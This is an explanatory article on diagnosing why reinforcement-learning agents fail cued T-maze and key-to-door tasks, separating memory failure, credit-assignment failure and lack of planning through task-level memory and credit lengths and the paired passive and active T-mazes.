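# Separating memory failure from planning failure in tasks where the goal cue disappears before the choice

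## The tasks and the ways an agent can fail them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that receives observations from an environment and responds to each with an action, usually to earn a numerical reward. The current observation is often enough to choose well, but some tasks are designed so that it isn't. The information needed for the choice can appear early and be gone by the time the agent must act. An early action that earns no reward can also determine whether one will be available much later. Researchers use such tasks to study memory and foresight in agents that learn.

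Two small tasks, the cued T-maze and the key-to-door task, recur throughout research on identifying why an agent failed. When an agent fails one of them, it is hard to identify the cause from the failure alone. An agent that takes the wrong turn may have lost the information it needed. One that skips a useful early action may have learned nothing about it, because in training the reward came too late to strengthen it. Either agent may instead never work out the consequences of its actions and only repeat whatever was rewarded in the past. These problems need different remedies. For example, extra memory doesn't help an agent that has forgotten nothing.

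### The cued T-maze

The T-maze came to artificial intelligence from animal psychology. *Rodent maze studies* (Wijnen, Genzel and van der Meij, 2024) traces it to the early twentieth century, when Yerkes tested earthworms in a T-shaped apparatus and Hunter trained rats in a T-shaped box to alternate between left and right. Tolman then found that rats tend to alternate spontaneously. To do so, a rat must remember which arm it visited last, so a drop in alternation can indicate impaired short-term memory. The delayed-response test, which Jacobsen used with primates, is a closer precedent for tasks with a vanishing cue. The biographical article *Patricia Goldman-Rakic* describes the procedure: the animal sees where a reward is, an opaque screen blocks its view for a few seconds, and it then chooses between two or more places. The correct place changes from trial to trial, so the animal can't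 rely on a fixed habit.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker built a T-maze for a learning program. Each episode, or complete trial, starts at the end of a corridor, where the agent receives a three-digit cue. The cue is either 011 or 110 and indicates whether the goal lies north or south of the junction ahead. Once the agent steps east, every corridor cell gives the digits 101, whichever cue came first. At the junction the digits are 010, again regardless of the cue, and the agent must go north or south. The correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one gives −0.1. Either turn ends the episode, and the next one places the goal at random. Bakker kept movement easy so that control problems would not interfere with a test of long delays.

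An *observation* is what the agent receives at one step, which in this corridor is three digits. The task is *partially observable* because the current observation does not fully identify the situation. The agent sees 010 whichever side the goal is on. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, so it can do no better than guess at the junction, and its best success rate is one half. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Many algorithms discount it by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. Distant rewards count for less when γ is below 1. Training by reinforcement means running many episodes and adjusting the policy so that actions followed by a higher return become more likely.

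Bakker trained ten agents at each of several corridor lengths between 5 and 70. All the agents with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose learned gates control what enters and leaves its internal store, succeeded at lengths up to 50, and fewer did beyond that. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same maze but trains agents to copy an expert's actions instead of learning from reward. In one variant with a two-way cue, agents from all eight training runs remembered the cue and turned correctly in corridors of 5 and 10 steps, compared with three of eight at 40 steps and five of eight at 80.

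### The key-to-door task

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-phase version of the key-to-door task in a simulated 3-D world. The agent begins in two small connected rooms with a key somewhere on the floor. If it touches the key, the key disappears and a black rectangle covers part of the view for a second, but no reward follows. After five seconds, the environment moves the agent to an open square scattered with apples for the distractor phase, which lasts thirty seconds. Each apple is worth 5 points, and an agent that gathers all of them earns about 180 points on average. Nothing in this phase depends on the key. In the last phase, the agent stands in a short corridor facing a locked door. If it touched the key earlier, the door opens when the agent walks into it, and the object behind it is worth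 10 points. Otherwise, the door stays shut and the agent earns nothing in this phase.

Learning to pick up the key is a problem of *credit assignment*, which means working out during training which earlier actions produced a later reward. It is hard because the agent chooses an action 15 times a second, so at least 450 steps separate the key from the prize. With a discount factor of 0.96, one of the values Hung and colleagues used, a 10-point reward is worth only about a ten-millionth of a point at the key. With 0.998 it is still worth about 4 points, but the return at the key also includes a large and variable reward from apples, which makes the key's contribution hard to detect. *Look Back* (2026) still uses a simplified version of the task for the same purpose, with randomly valued distractor rewards between the key and the door.

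Both tasks have an early event, a delay and a late payoff, but they differ in what the agent must remember at the moment of choice. At the T-junction, the correct turn depends on the cue. At the door, as Hung and colleagues point out, the best move is to walk forward whatever happened earlier. An agent that picked up the key and then completely forgot doing so would still walk into the door and collect the 10 points. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) therefore classes key-to-door as a task whose best policy needs only a short memory, although learning it requires credit assignment across almost the whole episode.

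Failure at key-to-door is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. It is still some evidence, because memory can matter during training even when it doesn't matter for the final move. An agent that recalls the key can predict whether opening the door will bring a reward, and the learning algorithm that Hung and colleagues propose uses such recall to credit the earlier pickup. If the last room also held a small reward that the agent could take only by giving up on the door, the right final move would depend on whether the agent had the key.

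### Three failures and two imitations

*Memory failure* means that the agent encountered the cue, but the cue does not guide the later choice. Hung and colleagues divide the task into memorising the cue, maintaining it over the delay and retrieving it for the choice, and the agent can fail at each step. The cue may never enter the agent's internal state or memory store. It may enter but then fade or be overwritten by later input, which is a failure of *retention*, meaning keeping the cue until the choice. Or the cue may still be stored when the agent reaches the junction, but the policy does not use it. In work on animal memory, *Cognitive Reserve in Model Systems for Mechanistic Discovery* similarly lists encoding and maintenance as separate components of working memory.

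An agent can fail by retaining a cue it should have replaced. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chains T-mazes together, with a new cue at the start of each corridor that cancels the previous one. An agent that remembers its first cue perfectly but doesn't replace it will turn the wrong way whenever the current cue is different. A test of retention alone would not detect this failure.

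*Credit-assignment failure* means that training never strengthened a useful early action, because the reward came too late or noise obscured it. The agent leaves the key on the floor, or touches it only by accident, even though its memory may be excellent.

The two failures are less separate in training than these definitions suggest. Ni and colleagues observe that learning what to remember depends on later reward, and according to Bakker, long delays are difficult because the agent must discover that an early observation is connected to a much later decision. A network may therefore ignore the road sign because no learning signal ever linked it to the turn. It is sensible to classify failures by what the trained agent lacks. If the agent saw the sign but the sign has no influence on the turn, that is a memory failure, whatever went wrong in training.

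*Planning* means choosing an action by working out its future consequences at the time of choice. An agent can get full marks on both tasks without planning, since key-to-door requires only a habit of fetching the key and then walking forward. The lack of planning becomes visible when the habit no longer leads to reward. *Breaking Habits* (2025) gives an example in a seven-cell corridor, with the key near one end and the door at the other. The agent can see both its position and whether it holds the key. Since training always starts in the same cell, on the key's side of the corridor, the agent can learn to treat its position as proof that it has the key. If it then starts next to the door without the key, it keeps moving towards the door and gets no reward. The agent can see that it lacks the key, so this is not a memory failure. An agent that worked out the consequences correctly would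 turn back, but one that planned with a mistaken picture of the corridor might also keep going, so this behaviour doesn't prove that the agent isn't planning.

An agent that leaves the key behind in the full task has usually neither learned from reward to pick it up nor inferred that a locked door was coming. An agent can make that inference only if it already knows something about the later phases.

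Two other problems can produce the same wrong turns even when none of these failures occurs at the moment of choice. One is that the agent never saw the cue. Hung and colleagues placed a coloured square somewhere in the two starting rooms, and after a phase of collecting apples, the agent had to pick the matching colour from four pads. The matching pad paid 10 points and the others 1, so random picking averages 3.25. An agent with memory scored about 4.5, but it had moved at random through the opening phase. Hung and colleagues attributed the small gain over chance to episodes in which it happened to see the square, though the score alone could be mistaken for evidence of weak memory.

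The agent may also fail because it cannot carry out the moves. Bakker's pole-balancing experiment includes a check for this. The effects of the two control actions swap at random between episodes, and the agent can see which version it is in only for the first 50 steps. An older type of recurrent network learned to balance the pole only for those 50 steps. It could evidently balance the pole while the cue was visible, so a lack of motor skill does not explain why it failed afterward. Ni and colleagues make a similar check in their own T-maze, where the agent loses points for falling behind on the way to the junction. They treat a return above zero as a sign that the agent reaches the junction.

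An agent can miss a cue because its memory is bad. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulates agents in a T-maze where the cue is an object in a side room. With perfect memory, the agent visits the room once and goes straight to the goal. With a 70% chance of losing the memory, it learns to go back and check. With no memory, it learns to guess without visiting the room, which is reasonable because seeing the cue wouldn't help it. An observer who recorded only that this agent never saw the cue would blame its exploration instead of its memory.

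### What a success rate leaves open

Suppose that the two goals are equally likely, that the agent always reaches the junction, and that it guesses when it has not seen the cue. Then

success = P(cue seen) × P(correct given seen) + P(not seen) × ½

A score of 0.65 fits an agent that sees the cue in 30% of episodes and remembers it perfectly: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × ½ = 0.65. It also fits an agent that always sees the cue and chooses correctly 65% of the time, as well as many combinations in between, such as seeing the cue in 60% of episodes and choosing correctly in 75% of those. If the agent guesses whenever it has missed or forgotten the cue, its expected score is ½ + ½ × P(seen) × P(remembered given seen), so the score determines only the product of the two probabilities.

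The score of 4.5 in the colour-matching task is ambiguous in the same way. Assuming the agent always reaches a pad, it could be seeing the cue in about 19% of episodes and recalling it perfectly, or seeing it in every episode but choosing the right pad only 39% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires more than the score, and the record of the agent's movements is enough to do it.

Ni and colleagues, like many others, report means over ten separately trained agents, which allows another interpretation of an intermediate score. A mean of 0.65 could come from 30% of the agents solving the maze every time and the rest guessing, with no single agent having a mediocre memory. For Key-to-door, the formula becomes success = P(key picked up) × P(prize collected given key), with no term for lucky guesses. A low score there mostly reflects how seldom the agent picks up the key.

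Forgetting should grow with time, so testing longer delays may help identify memory failure. *Testing spatial working memory in pigs using an automated T-maze* reports that pigs alternated at close to their best level from the start, and that their performance fell when the experimenters put delays between trials. Because the pigs had no rule to learn, the fall suggests a memory failure. The decline of Bakker's agents in long corridors is harder to interpret, since he trained a new set of agents at each length. A longer corridor gives the cue more time to fade, but it also puts more steps between the cue and the reward from which the agent must learn to store it.

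High scores can also mislead, because an agent can succeed without holding the cue in memory. Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues (2018) warn in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* that an agent in a 3-D corridor may keep to one side as a reminder of which way to turn. Their T-maze prevents this by holding the agent for 280 steps in a tiny space where it can neither move nor change what it sees.

Each failure, when it occurs alone, predicts a different pattern of behaviour:

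| Failure | In the cued T-maze | In the key-to-door task |
|---|---|---|
| Memory failure | Reaches the junction, but turns correctly only about half the time even when it saw the cue | Little effect at the door: an agent that has the key still walks forward and collects the prize |
| Credit-assignment failure | Where seeing the cue takes a detour, skips the detour and guesses; turns correctly when it happens to see the cue | Leaves the key, or touches it by accident; collects the prize whenever it happens to have the key |
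| No planning | Turns correctly once trained; repeats the old turn when a change in the maze or the rewards makes it wrong | Fetches the key if reward has strengthened the habit; keeps to the routine when a new starting point makes it useless |

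## How much memory and how much credit assignment a task requires

A researcher can often work out what a task demands before training an agent. The task's rules determine how far back the agent must remember and how long a good action takes to increase reward. Ni and colleagues define both demands as numbers of steps. Knowing them helps narrow down why an agent fails. For example, if the best policy needs only the last two observations, the failure can't be due to a lack of long-term memory.

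In a post, Ni and colleagues informally illustrate the difference between memory and credit assignment with two people opening a safe. Alice uses a passcode she set a month earlier, so she has to remember it for a month, but she gets the money as soon as she enters it. Bob picks up a key, which he can see from then on, and opens the safe a month later. He has almost nothing to remember, but he gets no money for picking up the key until a month later.

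### Four memory lengths

At step t, the agent's history hₜ consists of the observations o₁ to oₜ and the actions a₁ to aₜ₋₁. Let hₜ(n) be the last n observations and the actions between them. A memory length is the smallest n for which hₜ(n) serves a given purpose as well as hₜ does, for every step t and every possible history hₜ.

For the *reward memory length*, the purpose is to predict the current reward rₜ. The condition is

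E[rₜ | hₜ, aₜ] = E[rₜ | hₜ(n), aₜ]

where E means the expected value, or average over chance. The *transition memory length* is the smallest n that suffices to predict the next observation:

P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ(n), aₜ)

Both of these belong to the task. The *policy memory length* belongs to a particular policy π, and it is the smallest n for which the policy's choices depend only on the recent part of the history:

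π(aₜ | hₜ) = π(aₜ | hₜ(n))

The *value memory length* is also a property of a policy π. The value Q(hₜ, aₜ) is the expected return from taking action aₜ now and then following π. The value memory length is the smallest n for which an estimate based on hₜ(n) equals the estimate based on hₜ. When the current observation fully identifies the situation, none of the memory lengths that matter for acting well exceeds 1.

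The main theorem of Ni and colleagues connects the four. A task may have several optimal policies, so take one with the shortest memory. Then

policy memory ≤ value memory ≤ max(reward memory, transition memory)

The best policy for a partially observable task is often hard to find, but the two lengths on the right come from the rules of the task. Anyone who knows the rules can therefore set an upper limit on the memory that optimal behaviour needs.

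The first step of the proof is that policy memory can't exceed value memory. Suppose the optimal policy with the shortest memory used the last 20 steps, but the last 10 were enough to calculate its values. An agent could then do at least as well by picking the highest-valued action from those 10 steps alone, so the original policy wouldn't have the shortest memory. The second step is an upper bound on value memory. A value is a sum of expected future rewards, and calculating it requires the reward rules, the transition rules and the agent's own future choices. Those choices begin one step from now, so they depend on at most the last (policy memory − 1) steps from the present. Value memory is therefore at most the largest of reward memory, transition memory and (policy memory − 1). If the last of these were strictly the largest, policy memory would have to be smaller than itself, so both policy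 memory and value memory are at most the larger of reward memory and transition memory.

The transition term matters in Memory Maze, where the agent collects coloured balls in a prescribed order. Each reward depends only on the current observation and action, so the reward memory length is 1. The best policy still has to remember the maze's layout, perhaps for most of a 4,000-step episode. By the theorem, the transition memory must be long too. This is because what the agent sees around a corner depends on a maze it saw earlier.

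The theorem gives only an upper bound, which can be far higher than the memory a task requires. In Repeat First, the agent earns reward whenever its action repeats the first observation of the episode. Predicting the reward can require the full history, up to 831 steps, but the best policy needs a memory of only 2 steps because an agent that answered correctly one step ago can copy its last action.

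### Credit assignment length

For credit assignment, Ni and colleagues look forward from an action instead of backward from a reward. Let Gₙ(hₜ, a) be the expected sum of the next n rewards if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. A *greedy* action, a*, is one with the highest expected return over the whole remainder of the episode. The credit assignment length after history hₜ is the smallest n for which some greedy action satisfies

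Gₙ(hₜ, a*) > Gₙ(hₜ, a′) for every non-greedy action a′

The credit assignment length at a given history is the number of steps before the best action begins to yield more reward than its alternatives. A policy's length is the largest value over all histories the policy can encounter, so one action whose advantage appears late is enough to make it long. A task's length is the smallest value over its optimal policies. The minimum is needed because optimal policies can differ in length. Ni and colleagues construct a small task with two optimal policies whose lengths are 2 and 3.

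Changing the rewards can change the credit length without changing the memory length. Suppose an agent always sees its position and has to reach a goal. If every step earns a reward that depends on the distance to the goal, a good move leads to a better reward almost immediately, and the credit length is about 1. If the agent earns a reward only when it reaches the goal, the credit length at the start is about the number of steps to the goal. The memory length is 1 in both cases.

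The definition also matches how a common family of learning algorithms works. After each step, the algorithm adjusts its estimate V of how good a situation s is:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α(rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))

Here α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. One such update moves information about a reward back by one step. The credit length is the number of updates, applied backwards along an episode, needed before the better action has the higher estimated value.

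### Two T-mazes with five steps

Ni and colleagues designed two T-mazes with the same memory length but different credit lengths. In the *passive* maze, the agent starts on the square that shows the cue. In the *active* maze, the cue is one step to the left of the start, and the junction is to the right. Rewards are not discounted in either maze. An episode lasts T steps, and with T = 5 the memory and credit lengths can be worked out by hand.

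The passive maze has positions 0 to 4, with the start and cue at 0 and the junction at 4. The agent has four steps to reach the junction and a fifth for the turn. After each step t from 1 to 4, it loses ¼ point if it has not reached position t. The correct turn earns 1 point. The only optimal policy moves right four times and then turns towards the goal, for a return of 1. A memoryless policy can also reach the junction on time but must guess the turn, so it averages ½. An agent that never leaves the start loses ¼ point four times and ends with −1.

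The turn at step 5 depends on the cue in o₁, so any optimal policy needs all five observations, which is a memory length of 5. In Repeat First an agent can use its previous action as a reminder, but here every optimal action before the junction is "right", whichever cue came first, so an optimal agent's past actions carry no information about the cue.

The credit length is 1. At each of steps 1 to 4, an agent that is exactly on schedule receives no penalty for moving right and an immediate penalty of ¼ for any other action, because any other action puts it behind. At step 5, the correct turn immediately earns 1 and the wrong turn earns 0.

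The active maze has positions 0 to 3. The cue is at 0, the start at 1 and the junction at 3. Step 1 carries no penalty. The agent loses ⅓ point if its position is below 1 after step 2, another ⅓ if it is below 2 after step 3, and another ⅓ if it is below 3 after step 4. The following table compares an agent that first moves left with one that first moves right, assuming each plays as well as it can afterwards.

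| Step | Position required | Position if the first move is left | Total reward so far | Position if the first move is right | Expected total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0, where it sees the cue | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | turn | correct goal | 1 | guessed goal | ½ |

G₁ through G₄ are 0 for both first moves, even though the agent that skips the cue reaches the junction early and has to wait there. Only G₅ differs, at 1 for the move toward the cue and ½ for the move that skips it. The credit length is therefore 5, or T. Every other action of the optimal policy still has a credit length of 1, so the first move alone accounts for the whole difference between the mazes.

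Changing course after moving right doesn't help. If the agent goes back for the cue, it sees the cue after step 3, loses ⅓ point on each of steps 3 and 4, and runs out of time before it can turn.

Ni and colleagues also give the memory length of the active maze as T. The cue arrives in the second observation, so choosing the final turn requires only the last four of the five observations. This difference of one is negligible in a corridor of several hundred steps. Predicting the next observation can still require the full history, because what the agent observes in the corridor depends on all its earlier moves.

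The advantage in the last row of the table exists only for an agent that uses the cue, since an agent that guesses expects ½ whether or not it visited the cue. So in the active maze, an agent gets credit for seeking the cue only if it already has some working memory of it, whereas the passive maze shows the cue regardless of what the agent does. Ni and colleagues used this contrast by training agents on both mazes.

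### Key-to-door and the benchmarks

The key-to-door task has a different profile. Its policy memory is short, since walking to the door is right with or without the key. But the door's reward depends on an event near the beginning of the episode, so the reward memory length is T, and value memory is long for the same reason. In this task, the theorem's upper bound on policy memory is T, which is far longer than the policy memory the task requires.

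Picking up the key and leaving it give the same expected rewards until the door, because the apples in the distractor phase are available either way. Picking up the key has a higher expected reward only at the end, so the credit length is T. Bob's safe differs only in that Bob can see his key throughout, so even predicting the reward takes no long memory.

Ni and colleagues estimated these quantities by hand for about thirty task entries, using the task definitions. In the selection below, T is the largest episode length that they or earlier researchers used.

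| Task | Intended to test | T | Memory of the best policy | Larger of reward and transition memory | Credit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | Memory | 1,500 | T | T | 1 |
| Bakker's T-maze | Memory | 70 | T | T | T |
| Colour matching, cue shown to the agent | Memory | 600 | T | T | at most 18 |
| Repeat First | Memory | 831 | 2 | T | 1 |
| MiniGrid-Memory, 17 × 17 | Memory | 1,445 | at most 51 | T | at most 51 |
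| Umbrella Length | Credit assignment | 100 | 1 | 1 | T |
| Key-to-door | Credit assignment | 530 | short | T | T |
| Delayed Catch | Credit assignment | 280 | 1 | T | T |
| Active T-maze | Credit assignment | 500 | T | T | T |
| Colour matching, agent must find the cue | Credit assignment | 600 | T | T | T |

Many of these tasks were designed to test memory but also test credit assignment. Five existing memory benchmarks, including Bakker's maze, have both a memory length of T and a credit length of T. Bakker's maze resembles the passive T-maze, but the agent is not penalized for moving the wrong way along the corridor, so the reward doesn't distinguish a wasted step from a useful one until the episode ends.

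The overlap is even greater among the tests of credit assignment. Of the eight entries in that group, only Umbrella Length has short memory lengths of every kind. Its first action determines a reward at the end, with random rewards in between, and the agent can always see its current situation. The other seven have long reward or transition memory, although in several of them, including Delayed Catch, the best policy needs only the current observation. As with key-to-door, memory might still help an agent learn Delayed Catch, where the score comes only at the end.

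A long episode is also little evidence that a task requires long memory. In the MiniGrid maze, the agent sees an object in one room and later has to choose the matching one. It has up to 1,445 steps, but an efficient agent finishes within 51, three times the side length of the maze, so it never needs to remember anything for longer than that. Other tasks in the survey require only short memory and short credit assignment, so they are unsuitable for testing either over long delays.

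Some older tasks isolate memory. Memory Length, for example, has a memory length of T and a credit length of 1, like the passive maze. Ni and colleagues chose not to use it because the agent's actions cannot affect what it observes, which reduces the task to supervised learning.

### How many alternatives the memory must distinguish

A memory length measures how long the agent must keep something, but not how much it must keep. One bit is enough for a left-right cue whether the corridor has 5 steps or 1,500. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, derive a limit based on quantity. Suppose that the agent must choose the correct one of K equally likely targets, and that what it sees at that moment gives no information about which is correct. If its memory can take M different values, then

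P(correct) ≤ min(1, M/K)

The derivation starts from the probability of being right. Let m be the memory value, o the observation at the junction, y the correct target and π(y | m, o) the probability that the agent chooses it:

P(correct) = Σ P(m, o, y) × π(y | m, o), summed over all m, o and y

For each combination of m and o, the agent does best by always choosing the most likely target y. So the sum is at most the total, over all m and o, of the largest P(m, o, y) for any y. Each P(m, o, y) is at most P(o, y), which equals P(o)/K because the K targets are equally likely and the observation is uninformative. Summing P(o)/K over all observations gives 1/K, and summing that over the M memory values gives an upper bound of M/K.

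Informally, each memory value can point to one target, so M values cover at most M of the K possibilities. With no memory, M is 1 and the success rate is at most 1/K, which is ½ at a T-junction and ¼ with four branches. An agent with two bits has four memory values and can't exceed 25% on 16 branches. Perfect performance takes at least log₂K bits. The bound also gives the minimum memory needed for a given success rate. An agent whose true success rate is 80% with 16 branches must distinguish at least 13 values, since 0.8 × 16 = 12.8.

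The condition about the final observation fails if the agent keeps to one side of the corridor as a reminder of the cue. A memoryless policy could then beat 1/K without contradicting the theorem.

The bound only weakly constrains most neural networks. Their internal states consist of many continuous numbers, so M can be large, and they rarely fail because the cue could not fit. The bound is most useful as a baseline. Shchendrigin and colleagues trained a network without memory on five two-choice mazes in which markers along the corridor can change the meaning of the cue. It scored between 0.41 and 0.51, close to the limit of ½.

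In their multi-branch corridor with eight branches and no markers, all eight types of agent, including their new ALER agent, scored 0.03 or less, below the 0.125 expected from blind guessing. The rewards can explain this gap, but forgetting can't. An agent loses 1 point for choosing a wrong branch, so guessing among eight has an expected return of −0.75 even before the small penalty for each step. An agent that never picks a branch loses only 0.20 by the end of the episode. Never choosing is therefore the better policy until the agent learns to read the cue, and its success rate under that policy doesn't measure what it remembers.

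Shchendrigin and colleagues also show that a task can require more memory when later events change the cue's meaning. If markers only reverse a left-right cue, the agent can update its answer at each marker and needs two memory values. If another kind of marker restores the original cue, the agent must remember both the original direction and whether the current answer is reversed, which requires four values. Their most demanding set of markers requires ten. These are minimums for an agent that answers correctly after every possible sequence of markers, and they don't depend on the corridor's length.

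### Whether the cue is still in the input

A long memory length doesn't necessarily require the agent to carry the cue forward. Transformer networks receive a window of recent steps as input and can look up any of them directly. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) argues that a test of long-term memory must place the cue outside this window.

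Let W be the *context length*, the number of steps that the agent can process at once. If an event starts at step tₑ and lasts Δt further steps, and the agent uses it at step tᵣ, then the distance is

ξ = tᵣ − tₑ − Δt + 1

A task counts as a test of short-term memory when ξ ≤ W and of long-term memory when ξ > W, where ξ is the number of steps from the cue through the choice and W is the number of steps in the agent's input window. In the five-step passive maze, the cue appears at step 1 and the choice comes at step 5, so ξ = 5. An agent with a five-step window can still read the cue when it chooses, but an agent with a four-step window has to preserve it some other way. A recurrent network such as an LSTM takes in one step at a time, so W = 1 and it must keep anything older in its internal state.

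By this standard, the same maze can test either retention of a cue or retrieval of it from the input, depending on the agent. Ni and colleagues gave their networks a context as long as the episode, so the cue stayed in their transformers' input even in a 1,500-step corridor. Success there shows that a transformer can learn to find one relevant observation among 1,500, but it doesn't show that a transformer can retain a cue that has left its context.

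Varying the delay between cue and choice can hide a failure of long-term memory. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a transformer agent in the MiniGrid maze with context windows of 22 and 14 steps. With the distance fixed at 22 steps, the agent with the shorter window failed. When the distance varied from 7 to 22 steps, both versions did well, evidently because many cues were still in the shorter window at the moment of choice. A test of long-term memory alone needs a window shorter than the smallest distance in the task, which here means at most 6 steps.

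In a second experiment, training difficulty obscured the distinction. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on recorded T-maze episodes and tested them in corridors of other lengths. The transformer failed once the cue fell outside its window, while the LSTM could handle corridors longer than any in its training, provided it had trained successfully. But with 300-step training episodes, the transformer scored 100% and the LSTM 87%, and with 600- and 900-step episodes the LSTM's performance collapsed. Comparing them only at the training lengths would have favoured the transformer, even though it can't remember beyond its window.

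Cherepanov and colleagues treat memory and credit assignment as a single ability to connect distant events, so their distance ξ does not replace the credit length. To attribute a failure to retention, an experimenter has to check that the cue lies outside the window and that the actions leading up to the choice receive prompt feedback.

### What the lengths leave out

Ni and colleagues acknowledge several omissions in their measures. Credit length compares expected rewards, so it doesn't account for how much those rewards vary. In key-to-door, the apples cancel out of the comparison on average, so the credit length is the same whether each apple's value is fixed or highly random, even though the random version is harder for a learning agent. Memory length also leaves out the number of bits the agent must store, which the M/K bound addresses, and the effect of noisy observations on what it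 has stored.

Because the credit length is defined as the smallest n, it also doesn't show whether an action that leads at first falls behind over a longer span. Suppose an action earns 1 point now, loses 2 points at the fourth step and earns 5 at the end, while its alternative earns nothing. The action's credit length is 1 because it leads immediately, but an agent that judged actions over four steps would reject it because it is 1 point behind over that span.

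Exact values are also hard to compute. With full observability, the worst-case number of operations needed to find the credit length grows with the square of T, which is manageable for small tasks. The worst-case number for the memory length grows exponentially, because the number of possible histories does. For a task with four actions and four possible observations, Ni and colleagues' formula gives about 2.6 million operations at T = 5 and about 10⁴⁸ at T = 50. For this reason, they estimated the benchmark values by hand and gave some only as "long" or "short". Toy mazes are useful partly because their rules are simple enough for exact answers.

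Both lengths describe which actions are best and when their benefits arrive, but not how an agent arrives at its choice, so neither measures planning. In the active T-maze, one agent may work out from a map that it should go left for the cue, while another goes left by habit. The two can have identical policies, and therefore the same lengths. Failure doesn't distinguish planning from habit either. In the five-step maze, a planner that looks only four steps ahead finds zero reward on both paths, and so does a learner whose updates carry reward back only four steps.

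## Paired mazes that differ in whether the agent must seek the cue

Training the same kind of agent in both T-mazes can test memory and credit assignment separately. The mazes require almost the same memory, but in the active one the agent must also take a detour to see the cue, and the reward for that detour comes only at the end. If an agent solves the passive maze but fails the active one at the same length, the most likely reason is that it failed to assign credit to the detour.

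This argument holds only if the agent solves the passive maze. An agent that fails both mazes may just have a poor memory, so its failure in the active maze is no evidence about credit assignment. The pair also can't identify an agent that assigns credit well but remembers badly, because solving either maze requires remembering the cue.

### The 2023 results

Ni and colleagues compared an LSTM with a small transformer built like the language model GPT-2. For the T-mazes, both agents learned by double deep Q-learning (DDQN), in which a network estimates the value of each action and the agent takes the highest-valued one, apart from occasional random moves. Any difference between the two agents should therefore come from their memory networks. At each maze length, Ni and colleagues trained ten agents from different random starting points until performance stopped improving or training reached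 10 million steps.

They also used another algorithm, SAC-Discrete, to train agents with image input on key-to-door and Passive Visual Match. Passive Visual Match is the version of colour matching that shows the agent the cue, here with three colours to choose from.

| Task | Lengths tested | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | 50–1,500 | Solves every length | Falls below the guessing score of 0.5 from 250 |
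| Active T-maze | 20–500 | Ahead of the LSTM around 100, fails at 250 | Fails at 250 |
| Passive Visual Match | 60–1,000 | Slightly ahead above 120, but close to the guessing rate of ⅓ | Slightly behind the transformer above 120 |
| Key-to-door | 60–500 | Ahead of the LSTM around 100, low success at 250 | Low success at 250 |

In the T-mazes, the transformer could use a cue from 1,500 steps earlier when every episode began at the cue, but it failed in a maze one-sixth as long when the cue was one step to the left of the start.

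Forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the LSTM's failure in the passive maze. The LSTM agents' mean score was below the score expected from guessing, which suggests that some of them also fell behind schedule in the corridor or never completed the turn.

Transformers with two or four layers did much better than single-layer ones in active mazes up to length 100 and in key-to-door up to 120, but they still failed over long delays. Four layers did about as well as two, or worse. Extra layers made little difference to the LSTM.

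The way training signals travel may explain why the transformer did so well in only one of the mazes. To learn to keep a cue, a network needs a signal from the final turn about how it handled the first observation. *Memo* (2025) argues that attention, the operation by which a transformer looks up earlier inputs, gives this signal a direct path. In a recurrent network, the signal must pass back through every step in between. But attention doesn't shorten the path by which an agent learns to move left at the start. Standard DDQN updates carry that move's value back through the agent's value estimates one step at a time.

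### Whether the missing ability is credit assignment

Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment is the bottleneck in the active maze. They argue that the transformer has enough memory, because it solved much longer passive mazes, and that it can reach the junction, because its return is above zero.

A positive mean return shows that some agents reach the junction and turn correctly in some episodes, because the correct turn is the only source of positive reward. It doesn't show that all of them do. If six agents averaged 0.5 and four averaged −0.5, the mean would still be 0.1.

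A positive return also doesn't show whether the agent visited the cue. An agent that goes straight to the junction and guesses averages 0.5, and so does one that visits the cue every time and then forgets it. The experimenter could distinguish them by recording their first moves, or by forcing the trained agent to start by moving left. If the agent turns correctly after the forced move, its memory works and it has only failed to learn to seek the cue.

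Success in the passive maze makes forgetting a less likely explanation for failure in the active maze, but doesn't rule it out. It shows that the network can learn to remember the cue when it sees one in every episode. In the active maze, an agent that rarely visits the cue gets little practice remembering it.

The training settings give an idea of how little practice this could be. After the first tenth of training, Ni and colleagues reduced the chance of a random move to 1/T per step, where T is the length of the episode. They kept it this low because one wrong move can ruin an episode, and even at this rate only about 37% of long episodes contain no random move at all. Suppose that an agent in a 250-step active maze has come to prefer moving right at the start. If random moves are equally likely in all four directions, it will start by moving left once in every 1,000 episodes:

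1/250 × 1/4 = 1/1,000

Ni and colleagues list 4,000 training episodes for the active maze, which leaves 3,600 after the early exploration. The agent would therefore start by visiting the cue in only three or four of those episodes, and in about half of these a later random move would make it reach the junction late. In the passive maze, the agent would see the cue in all 8,000 listed episodes.

This estimate doesn't apply to every agent. The first step carries no penalty, so some agents may prefer moving left and would get as much practice with the cue as agents in the passive maze. The agents also reuse stored episodes in training, so a rare visit can influence more than one update. Still, Ni and colleagues' statement that the mazes need little exploration is more convincing for reaching the junction than for discovering that the cue is useful.

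Discounting is another complication. Ni and colleagues define the mazes without it but trained the agents with a discount factor of 0.99. In a 250-step active maze, visiting the cue raises the expected final reward by half a point, which is worth only about 0.04 points at the first move:

½ × 0.99²⁴⁹ ≈ 0.04

At 500 steps it is worth about 0.003. In the passive maze, the correct turn earns the full point immediately, however long the corridor is. The drop in the active maze is therefore consistent with a credit-assignment failure, but its size may depend partly on the discount factor. Repeating the experiment with a discount factor closer to 1 would show how much.

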